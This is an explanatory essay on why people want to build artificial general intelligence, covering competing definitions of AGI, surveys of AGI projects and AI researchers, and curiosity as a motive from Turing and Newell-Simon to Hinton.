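# Why people want to build artificial general intelligence

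## What is AGI, and what counts as a motive for building it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can do. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Large technology companies and some governments are spending heavily in the hope of building AGI, but they and the researchers they employ disagree about what it is. Their definitions are relevant to their motives, because people tend to define AGI by what they hope or fear it will do.

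### Where the term came from

Researchers wanted to build AGI before it had that name. According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction by Wang (2007, last updated February 2026), they set out to build thinking machines, turned mostly to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s as the ambitious projects failed, and returned to the general aim around 2004 to 2007.

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper warning about arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud used it to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to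 be conscious, as long as they could "replace human brains" in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

The term was coined again, independently, around 2002. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", a title Goertzel thought too controversial. As Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He liked the echo of the "g factor", the psychologists' name for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. He was less happy with "artificial", because he thought AGI was about more than making tools.

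### A scientific object and a substitute for labour

Goertzel and Legg both thought of intelligence as a broad ability. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) attributes to Goertzel the definition "ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter reached a similar definition by collecting psychologists' definitions and looking for what they shared: an individual, surroundings the individual does not fully know, and success at some goal. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

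They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent π acts in an environment μ, which sends back observations and rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments (with rewards kept within a fixed bound), and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula is more a theoretical standard than a usable test. It has no term for wages, usefulness or human beings, and even a dog or a fly has a score on it.

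OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares AI with people in the job market. "Highly autonomous" implies that no one has to supervise the system, and "outperform" implies that an employer would have reason to prefer it to a person. This is much closer to Gubrud's meaning than to Goertzel's, although Gubrud was describing a danger, while OpenAI was describing its mission.

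The two kinds of definition describe different machines. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, mentions a robot that can graduate from elementary school as one possible test of human-level AGI. Such a robot would be a major scientific result, but it would outperform almost nobody at paid work. Conversely, a thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one occupation and useless for anything else, might well meet the Charter's wording together. Someone studying the mind would learn little from them, though that might not matter to an investor.

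*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* gives the best defence of the economic approach, which is that it ties an abstract debate to a consequence people can measure and have reason to care about. The same review also points out that a system can displace a worker because it is cheap and scales well, without matching human cognition, and can match human cognition in areas where no labour market exists. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, add that a definition by economic value treats other kinds of work as worth less. They do not think any definition can be neutral, because calling a behaviour "intelligent" partly expresses approval of it. That seems true even of Legg and Hutter's formula, which scores success at goals and so treats success as the thing worth having.

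Other definitions fit other purposes just as closely. Forecasters interested in the pace of discovery sometimes ask when AI will handle all of scientific research, from hypothesis to experiment, a usage that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records alongside the economic ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead tests for the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person and explicitly excludes economic know-how. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites leaked documents showing that Microsoft and OpenAI had a "$100 billion definition of AGI". The two companies had an agreement that would have cut Microsoft off from the benefits of any AGI that OpenAI produced. Companies with such an agreement need a threshold they can base payments on, which a theory of intelligence does not give them.

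Definitions of AGI are not reliable evidence of motives for building it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives another definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. An author may also choose the economic definition simply because it is easier to check.

Superintelligence goes further than AGI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines it as a system whose cognitive abilities surpass those of human beings in virtually all domains, and which may be able to set its own goals. It might be reached through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each generation speeds up the next. The gap between AGI and superintelligence could be small. Gubrud noted that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would never tire, would have direct access to fast processors and databases,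 and could be copied without twenty years of education for each copy. Still, the distinction matters for motives, because someone who wants to create a successor to humanity probably has a use for superintelligence, while someone who only wants cheaper accounting has no evident use for it.

### Four things that go by the name of "reason"

An explanation of why a company is building AGI may describe its motive or its stated goal, among other things. A motive is what actually moves the people who make the decisions. A stated goal is the purpose they give in public, such as OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The two can coincide, and a stated goal is not necessarily false because it is flattering.

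A justification explains conduct that has already happened. In *Our principles* (April 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that some of what the company does looks "weird", including buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. He wrote that these choices are "driven by our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". He may well believe this, but we can't tell from the purchases whether his explanation is true, because a company trying to corner a market would buy the same computers.

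Incentives push people regardless of what they believe. Gubrud's paper gives a military example. Suppose that automated factories can copy themselves, so that a country's capacity to make weapons doubles with each generation of factories. A rival that starts one generation late then faces roughly twice its own force. Both governments could conclude that they cannot wait, even if neither wants a war or a bigger army. Incentives also work on a smaller scale. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI is a poor goal for the field. It describes a "goal lottery" in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt aims that lack adequate merit. One of its examples is the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks, which brings reputation and money even when the scores are a poor guide to performance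 in real use.

Mixing up motives and incentives leads to bad predictions. For example, if greed drives a project, replacing its leaders might change it, but if competition drives it, the new leaders will soon be doing much the same.

A further distinction cuts across these four. Some people want AGI as a means, to cures or wealth or security, and others want it for its own sake, because they wish to understand intelligence or because they think machines should succeed humanity. A rough test is to imagine offering the benefit without the machine. Someone who wants cures should be satisfied with a specialised program that finds them. Someone who wants to know how a mind works would feel cheated. So the people who want AGI as a means need an extra step in their argument, namely that nothing narrower will do, and the critical essay *Keep the Future Human* questions exactly that step. (Security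 is an awkward case, because there the benefit partly consists in having what a rival lacks.)

### What the evidence can show

Public statements are good evidence of what the speaker wants an audience to accept. They are better evidence of motive when they commit the speaker to a sacrifice. OpenAI's Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Outsiders can watch for such a case and see what OpenAI does, but the company has a good deal of discretion because it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Changes in wording also deserve some attention. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) presents Altman's new principles as giving less weight to AGI than the Charter did. That could reflect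 a change in OpenAI's aims or just a change in what the public is worried about.

Private letters and court exhibits are better evidence of motive than public statements. People writing to a co-founder about money or control have less reason to worry about their public image, and they usually wrote before they knew which version of events would later be convenient. But they were often trying to persuade someone, and a recruiting letter can be as much of a sales pitch as a press release. Court exhibits are also biased because each side's lawyers pick the passages that help their case. Even a revealing exhibit covers only a few people at a particular moment.

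Surveys reach the thousands of researchers who never end up in court, and anonymity makes it easier for them to be candid. But respondents may not know their own motives, and they may have different machines in mind. One common survey definition asks about AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is more likely than Legg and Hutter's wording to make respondents think about jobs. The respondents also may not be the people who make the decisions. *Keep the Future Human* argues that researchers stopped being in charge of AI as it turned from a research field into a product business. If so, even a perfect survey of researchers would not reveal the motives of executives and investors.

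Conduct is useful evidence of motive because people have to give something up to act. But several motives can lead to the same behaviour, as with Altman's computers. Conduct is most informative when two aims conflict and someone has to choose between them.

### A company that says it wants to cure disease

Suppose a company's leaders say they are building AGI to cure disease, and this really is their main motive. They would begin with the diseases that cause the most suffering and ask what stands in the way of treating each one. They would often need to fund a clinical trial or a factory, because a promising molecule has to be tested and manufactured before it can treat patients. They would give scarce computing power to biologists even when an office-software customer offered more for it. If a specialised program looked likely to reach a treatment before a general one, they would build the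 specialised program. They would share findings that others could turn into drugs, and they would welcome a competitor's cure.

If revenue is the main motive, the leaders build for whoever pays most. A general system then appeals to them regardless of its medical uses because, as *Keep the Future Human* observes, a company that has one can try every sector at once. Medical research continues where it earns money or good publicity. The company keeps its findings secret for as long as secrecy protects its lead, and it sees a competitor's cure as a lost market.

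Much of what these two companies do would look identical from outside. Both raise capital, compete for the same engineers and sell subscriptions, because finding cures takes money too. Leaders who sincerely think AGI is the fastest way to find all the cures would also pass over the specialised programs. The two aims are therefore easier to tell apart when they conflict, for instance when a paying customer and a malaria project need the same chips, or when there is a surplus to spend. Even then, a company's choices are weak evidence of its founders' motives, because if investors abandon companies that earn too slowly, the survivors will look revenue-driven whatever their founders wanted.

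The table lists the motives that recur in the debate over AGI. The last column gives the people who most typically hold each one, though many hold several. The entry for power is the most contested, since few people claim that motive for themselves and it is mostly critics who attribute it to others.

| Motive | What the holder wants from AGI | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | An understanding of intelligence, for its own sake | Academic researchers and the early AGI community |
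| Faster progress | Science and technology that advance faster than people can manage | Developers, governments |
| Saving lives | Cures that arrive sooner | Developers and advocates of rapid development |
| Replacing human work | Labour without workers | Companies that would sell or use it, and their investors |
| A successor to humanity | Machine minds that take humanity's place | Successionists, who think AI should, or may rightly, do so |
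| Rivalry | A lead over others, or at least no lag behind them | Competing developers, governments, military planners |
| Power | Control over who gets AGI and how they use it | Heads of companies and states |
| Money | Profit | Companies, investors |

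## What reasons do AGI developers and other AI researchers give?

In public, most companies building AGI say they want to benefit humanity, and most university groups say they want to advance knowledge. That was the main finding about goals in two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies threats to humanity as a whole. The second survey was published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so both are out of date. They are still useful, partly because they explain how each project's goal was determined.

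### How the surveys counted goals

In 2017 Seth Baum searched journals, conference proceedings and the web for every active AGI project in the world, and reported 45 in GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) widened the search to Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 72 active projects. The largest had more than 100 full-time staff, and the smallest looked like one person's hobby. OpenAI and DeepMind were both on the list, but Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek did not exist yet. The surveyors also left out groups working on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, unless a group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI, because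 there were too many to examine one by one.

The survey sorted each project's goals into categories based on its members' public statements. Humanitarian goals meant benefiting humanity as a whole, including by curing disease or ending poverty. Intellectual goals included building AGI as an achievement in itself and using it to answer other intellectual questions. Profit meant making money for the builders. Transhumanist goals concerned the good of advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. Other categories covered animal welfare and the good of ecosystems. Of the 72 projects, 19 had more than one goal.

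| Stated goal | Active in 2017, first search (45 projects) | Active in 2017, wider search (70 projects) | Active in 2020 (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectual | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None identified | 10 | 17 | 18 |

Most of the shift from intellectual to humanitarian goals between the first and last columns comes from the change in search method. The wider search used a database of companies, and 29 of the 39 projects new to the second survey were private. With that search, humanitarian projects already outnumbered intellectual ones in 2017, by 33 to 28. The change over the next three years was much smaller, with five more humanitarian projects and two fewer intellectual ones.

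Of the 45 company projects, 26 (58%) stated humanitarian goals, compared with 12 of the 27 other projects (44%). The difference was larger for intellectual goals, which 12 of the 15 academic projects (80%) stated, compared with only about a quarter of projects outside universities.

No project listed military advantage or personal benefit to its builders as a goal, although both goals are common in the literature on AGI. Nine projects had military connections, mostly research funding, and eight of those nine stated intellectual goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that the researchers and their universities were setting the goals, not the armed forces that funded them. They acknowledge that a government with serious military plans for AGI would probably keep them secret.

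### Why only three projects said they wanted profit

Three of the 72 projects surveyed stated profit as a goal, although 45 were based in for-profit companies. This is largely because the survey accepted only explicit statements by a project or its members, gave most weight to its leaders, and disregarded context. Being based in a for-profit company therefore did not count as evidence of a profit goal. Statements by a parent company did not count either, so Google's statements about its profits could not affect DeepMind's entry.

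Some companies advertised AGI as a product or a business solution but were not counted as seeking profit. This has some justification, because a company may sell AGI to pay for something else it cares about. Three companies (GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM) explicitly rejected profit as a goal. However, GCRI had already remarked that many companies in the first survey "presumably seek profit" without saying so. They have little reason to mention it, since investors take a profit motive for granted and it is unlikely to inspire recruits.

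The survey calls the coding of goals "especially interpretative", and some entries show how much depended on phrasing. AGi3, a Los Angeles company, wrote of its "goal of developing and commercializing" AGI, and the survey recorded a profit goal. Vincent Boucher described his company, Montréal AI, as "developing and commercializing the most significant technology ever created", but the survey recorded only humanitarian and intellectual goals for its AGI project. Perhaps this was because Boucher did not use the word "goal", or because he was describing the whole company, but neither seems like a large difference in what the two companies wanted.

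Projects that did not mention a goal were not always classified the same way either. ACT-R, a Carnegie Mellon University project that simulates human cognition, was assigned an intellectual goal because its website described academic research and did not mention any wider effects. A company that described its products but did not mention profit was not assigned a profit goal. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, whose formula for intelligence has no term for human beings, had no identified goal in 2017 but was assigned a humanitarian one in 2020, based on a line in Hutter's book that human-level AI is worth pursuing "to reap the benefits".

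DeepMind listed climate change as an important application, which could reflect concern for people or for nature. The surveyors interpreted it as concern for people because DeepMind had mentioned it in the context of helping humanity with its greatest challenges.

So the figures show reasonably well how projects liked to present themselves, but they are a poor guide to how many wanted money. The surveyors also found 39 other projects, mostly small companies, that used terms such as "AGI" or "superintelligence" but showed little sign of working on either, which supports this reading. They suggest that some may have used the words to attract attention, for instance from search engines. If so, the AGI label already had commercial value in 2020.

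### Did good intentions go with safety work?

Fitzgerald and colleagues also looked at whether projects engaged with AGI safety, which concerns the risk that an AGI could cause serious harm. Eleven of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals did, compared with 4 of the 11 with purely intellectual goals. This difference alone doesn't show that people who build AGI to help humanity take more care than people who build it out of curiosity.

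The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Two more engaged projects in the intellectual group would have closed the gap. If the 15 engaged projects were distributed at random among these 31, the intellectual group would have four or fewer about 27% of the time. Projects with no identified goal were engaged at about the same rate as the intellectual ones, at 7 of 18.

The "engaged" category is also broad. It included projects that only acknowledged safety as an issue, as well as those with dedicated safety work. AGi3 qualified because its founder, Peter Voss, said in an interview that AGI involved "risks and dangers". The survey therefore compared public statements about values with public statements about safety. An organisation that publishes a page about its values may well publish one about safety too, regardless of what work it does, while a small university group may publish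 neither.

Even a reliable correlation would not show the direction of cause. Someone who already worries about AGI might start a project to make it safe, and would naturally describe its purpose as humanitarian. The type of institution could also explain both the goals and the concern for safety, since the academic projects mostly had intellectual goals and academics have traditionally judged research by its intellectual merit. The paper also concludes that universities could review AGI research for risk, which does not depend on the correlation or its cause.

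### OpenAI by the same categories

By the GCRI categories, OpenAI's mission and Altman's "future of universal prosperity" are both humanitarian goals. The categories cover only stated purposes, so they would leave out the company's agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI would therefore get the same entry even if it were using its mission to make money, rather than raising money to carry it out.

The humanitarian category also includes projects with different goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that one project might aim at greater prosperity and another at greater freedom or happiness. This difference could greatly affect how an AGI is used. A company that measures the benefit to humanity in economic output has reason to automate as much work as it can, while one that cares most about freedom would have to consider who controls the machines.

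### What researchers at large think

Most AI researchers do not run AGI projects, and their views are more mixed than those projects' mission statements. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of them, which comes from University College London. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 of the people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. They analysed 4,260 replies. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 71% had doctorates.

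According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. The benefits they chose most often from a list were better access to education (75%) and easier jobs (72%), followed by better access to healthcare (57%) and help with household tasks (55%). When O'Donovan and colleagues asked about government funding, respondents favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI.

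These answers describe what researchers hope AI will do, but not why they work on it. A researcher may expect AI to improve schools but work on it because the problems are interesting. The benefits they chose also don't obviously require AGI, since a good tutoring program could improve access to education too.

Asked directly about AGI, 51% of the survey's respondents agreed that it is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest took neither side. The first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its findings. This belief could influence what researchers do more than any of their stated goals. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, a researcher who helps to build it changes only when it arrives and who builds it, not whether it gets built. GCRI's surveyors also found that most authors in the literature either supported building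 AGI or assumed that someone would build it anyway and so did not seriously consider whether to build it.

Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. It's not obvious why, since inevitability is just as good a reason to go slowly and prepare. Perhaps wanting AGI soon makes it easy to believe that nothing can stop it. The same group also seemed more fearful, although few named existential risk or the difficulty of controlling AI as their greatest worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable, who worried far more about hype).

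Tech Brew reports that four in ten of all respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured it. A majority thought the technology industry had too much say over research priorities. If they are right, the motives of university researchers may influence research less than their numbers suggest.

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, but that figure matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. They analysed replies from about 4% of the people they invited, and those with strong opinions about AI and society were probably more willing to answer. The questionnaire was also only in English and did not define AGI.

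The wording matters most for the survey's best-known result, that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first. The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A respondent who was very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about misinformation would have counted only under misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues fairly criticize earlier surveys that asked for the probability of human extinction, since a single number can hide a great deal of uncertainty. But asking for a single worry also hides information, because the answers show very little about how serious respondents thought the other risks were.

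### Choosing between safety and AGI

In a smaller survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked more directly whether AGI should be the goal. The survey was part of a study of the field's future (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of the 475 respondents were students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

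According to results quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23% preferred "the direct pursuit of AGI". The first option is hard to object to, and choosing it does not mean opposing AGI. An OpenAI employee who believed in the company's mission to build AGI that benefits everyone could choose it in good conscience. The result does suggest that most respondents would not accept AGI if the risks were too high. It is perhaps more interesting that nearly a quarter put the direct pursuit of AGI first even when the alternative sounded so reasonable.

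It is unclear how many people these percentages are based on. AAAI let respondents choose whether to answer questions on at least some topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). If the AGI questions were also optional, the results could come from a couple of hundred people with a particular interest in the subject.

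### Doubts about scaling

In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means training the same general kind of model with more data and computing power, and companies were spending billions on it. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who contributed to the AAAI study, thought this spending was misplaced because no comparable effort had gone into understanding how the models worked. His remarks appeared in New Scientist and were repeated in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*.

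Doubting that scaling will lead to AGI is different from doubting that AGI is worth building. A researcher who wants AGI very much may oppose scaling because it looks like a dead end that uses up funding. A company may have good commercial reasons to scale even if it never reaches AGI, because it can sell a better chatbot.

The respondents' backgrounds may explain part of their scepticism. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and rules. Three quarters of those who answered on embodied AI thought having a body was important for the future of AI research. Both groups were likely to see something missing from a language model that learns mainly from text. They may be right, but they had often spent their careers working on symbolic reasoning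 or embodied AI.

AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. The 76% is therefore only evidence of what researchers believed at that time about what scaling can do. The University College London survey is even older. Tech Brew pointed out that the survey's respondents answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before giving an answer.

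It is hard to say whether this progress refutes the sceptics, because the survey question did not make clear what counted as a "current approach". Reasoning models are language models with additional training and more computation, so believers in scaling can claim them as a success. Sceptics can reply that the additional training was a new idea and that size alone had not been enough.

Researchers seem to expect advanced AI sooner than they once did. Another survey of the field, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" refers to timing, not method, but people who expect advanced AI sooner probably have fewer doubts about the companies' current approach.

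## How far is AGI pursued out of curiosity?

Curiosity about the mind is the oldest motive for AI research, and it probably still brings many people into the field. It rests on the argument that the way to understand a mind is to build one. The argument fits the programs that researchers wrote by hand in the 1950s much better than it fits today's AI systems, which work even though their makers can't fully explain them.

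### Building as a test of understanding

The mathematician Alan Turing is best known for a test of machine intelligence that does not require anyone to understand the mind. Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game", in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He allowed that a machine might think very differently from a person, so a machine that played the game well would not show how people think.

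The following year, in a BBC radio talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) gave a reason for trying to build one anyway. He suggested that making a thinking machine could help us understand our own minds. His main aim was to defend the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains". If he was right, anyone who got a computer to think would also learn something about brains.

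*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955), which gave the field its name, made a similar assumption. It conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". On this view, researchers would first describe intelligence and then build a machine from the description. But its goals also included machines that could use language, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could solve at the time. Someone who just wanted useful machines would have had the same goals, so the proposal is not clear evidence of curiosity.

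Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon were more explicit about their scientific purpose. Their paper *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) treated a computer program as a theory of how people solve problems. They were not comparing the computer's circuits with the brain. In their view, a program describes behaviour the way a differential equation describes an electrical circuit, and the computer is only a convenient way to find out what the theory predicts.

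They argue that building a problem solver tests whether its builder understands problem solving. A theory of intelligence should be exact enough for a computer to run, because a vague theory can seem to explain almost anything. Saying that someone solved a puzzle by "insight", for example, only names what needs explaining. Running the program exposes gaps in the theory, because a computer, unlike a sympathetic reader, won't fill in a step the theorist forgot. If the program does solve the problem, the theorist has at least one complete account of how something could solve it.

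Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. They gave it the first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the foundations of mathematics, and let it use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38. They then erased those results and gave it one of the later theorems, which it had previously proved in about ten seconds, and it failed. When they restored one earlier theorem as a hint, it found a proof in fifteen minutes. People also depend on hints and on meeting problems in a helpful order, so both the program's difficulties and its successes were evidence for the theory.

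Newell and colleagues were well aware of the objection that two things can do the same job in different ways. They replied that mechanisms that can produce the behaviour deserve a good deal of credit, especially when rival theorists can't show that their own mechanisms would solve anything. The only rival theory they could specify completely was a search through every possibility, which would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

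This was a reasonable reply when there was only one serious program. It gets weaker once someone writes another that solves the same problems by different means, because solving them doesn't show which program resembles a person. The three also acknowledged that they had not fitted the Logic Theorist to data on human subjects, and that they built it "to get a program that would prove theorems in logic". Even in this work, the wish to understand people was mixed with a wish to build something that worked.

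Still, curiosity was clearly a large part of it. *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's account of the theory as it stood in 1970, begins with a magician pulling a rabbit from a hat. A spectator can enjoy the mystery or look for an explanation, and Simon and Newell identify the second response with science. The citation for their Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was printed with Newell and Simon (1976) and praised them for programs that embodied theories of human thought.

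### Machines that work before anyone can explain them

A large neural network can surprise the people who design it. They choose a training procedure and supply data, and the procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until its outputs are good. Nobody writes down the steps it uses to recognise a dog. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), networks of this kind improved dramatically from 2010 because of larger datasets and cheap video-game processors, "without any profound theoretical breakthrough".

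*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) argued against the claim that nobody can make a machine that thinks for you. Turing often argued that such a machine would have to learn by experience, probably with a teacher choosing some of the experiences. But people can teach a machine without being able to describe how it works, just as a school can produce a good mathematician without any of the teachers knowing how a mathematician's brain works.

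A neural network meets the demand for precision in one sense, because it is a program that runs, but its makers understand how it learned much better than they understand what it learned. In WNYC Studios' radio interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explains the brain itself in terms of a simple procedure. He says that a brain cell has to decide how much weight to give each incoming "ping", so that it can tell when it has received enough of them to go ping itself. "That's all you need to know to know how the brain works," he adds. Even if this is true of every cell, it doesn't explain how a person proves a theorem.

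A dispute over image captions shows that a working machine can leave basic questions about intelligence unsettled. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years of basic research before they could describe a picture. A month later Google announced a network that captioned one picture "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told The New Yorker that the network had only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. But he admitted that human intelligence might be the same sort of thing, in which case he was wrong. "How do you decide?" he asked. A program written as a theory would at least have given the two sides specific claims to dispute.

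The success of a network that nobody can explain can still help rule out some theories of intelligence, even if it doesn't supply a new one. Poggio's forecast failed, which is evidence that captioning needs less prior theory than he thought. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon reasoned that if the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks, AI has a very long way to go, but if it combines a couple of dozen general mechanisms, researchers might find them. Computer vision had become fairly good without anyone building a million tricks, and he took this as some evidence for general mechanisms.

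Defenders of building AGI can also reply that the explanation may come after the system is built. Interpretability researchers examine a trained network's internal activity to try to work out what it is computing. They have big advantages over neuroscientists because they can record every unit, repeat an input exactly, and change one connection to see what happens. Newell and colleagues had already noticed that machines are easier to study in this way. Psychologists have to guess how a person's words relate to their thoughts when they think aloud, but experimenters could trace that relation exactly in the Logic Theorist.

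Interpretability could make the old argument work again in reverse order, with researchers building first and understanding afterwards, but we can't yet assume that this will succeed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that a 2023 proposal by Morris and others defined levels of AGI by what systems can do, partly because researchers had so little insight into how many of them do it. Morris and colleagues left open whether interpretability would later allow a definition based on internal processes. Until then, a company could reach AGI by their definition while understanding very little about intelligence.

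Even a complete explanation of how a network thinks would not show whether people think the same way. Finding that out would require studying people. A developer motivated mainly by curiosity would presumably spend heavily on working out how its models think, but Stuart Russell complained that billions had been spent on scaling without a comparable effort to understand the models. That suggests that curiosity does not determine the largest budgets, though it may motivate the people who work under them.

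### The pull of a solvable problem

Wanting to understand something is different from wanting to see whether it can be done. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, gave a well-known description of the second motive in April 1954, at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. According to the transcript in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only once it has succeeded technically. He added that this was what happened with the atomic bomb.

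Oppenheimer was mainly talking about the hydrogen bomb, though The New Yorker presents this as a remark about "the bomb". In October 1949 a committee he chaired had advised the government against an all-out effort to develop a hydrogen bomb. Its members had moral objections, and two of them called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". The known design also looked doubtful. By early 1951 physicists had much better ideas, and Oppenheimer told the hearing that he could not very well imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known about them. This context makes the remark more disturbing, because he was suggesting that an attractive design would have softened the committee's objections to a weapon it considered a danger to humanity.

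There are reasons not to take Oppenheimer entirely at his word. The government had accused him of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, so it helped his case to say that he would have supported a good design. He also testified that the committee's objection was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". The builders of the atomic bomb had a wartime motive that had little to do with technical sweetness. Oppenheimer recalled that they worked harder than ever after Germany surrendered because they wanted the bomb ready before the war was over.

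Hinton made a similar admission about AI, which the New Yorker reported in 2015. After speaking at the Royal Society in London, he told Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of superintelligence, that he thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was still doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

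Hinton's remark is much better evidence of motive than a mission statement. He was talking informally to someone likely to disapprove, and he set aside the more flattering reasons without being pressed. His career also supports what he said, since he had stayed with neural networks through years when most researchers had given up on them. Stubbornness or ambition might also explain that, but the hope of getting rich probably doesn't. But he also told Bostrom that he did not expect AI to be achieved before 2070, so the worst dangers seemed a long way off when he could enjoy the discoveries right away. We therefore can't infer that he would have carried on if he had expected a catastrophe within a few years.

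Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 and has since become a prominent voice on the dangers of AI. In The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton* he calls himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks", but in 2015 he had already foreseen political abuse and pointed out that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Perhaps his sense of urgency changed more than his opinions did. The New Yorker's *Are We Doomed* (2024) recounts that when someone asked him how well safeguards would work, he said, "My advice is to be seventy-six." By then the largest technology companies had taken up the research, so it no longer depended on his curiosity or any one person's.

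### Would something narrower satisfy the curious?

If people want AGI in order to understand intelligence, they might be able to gain that understanding without building AGI. Much of the field took this route, turning to special-purpose programs and studying functions such as vision and speech separately. The results were useful (a program that recognises objects can help guide a forklift) and presumably interesting to the people who worked on them.

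The best reason to think this isn't enough is that generality itself may need explaining. IBM's chess program beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not play noughts and crosses, whereas a person can play both. Newell and colleagues expected the program a person uses for mathematics to resemble the one they use for chess, and thought that without such similarities there could be no theory of human problem solving. Mitchell was fairly optimistic in 2015 but still said that the field lacked a good architecture for combining its ideas.

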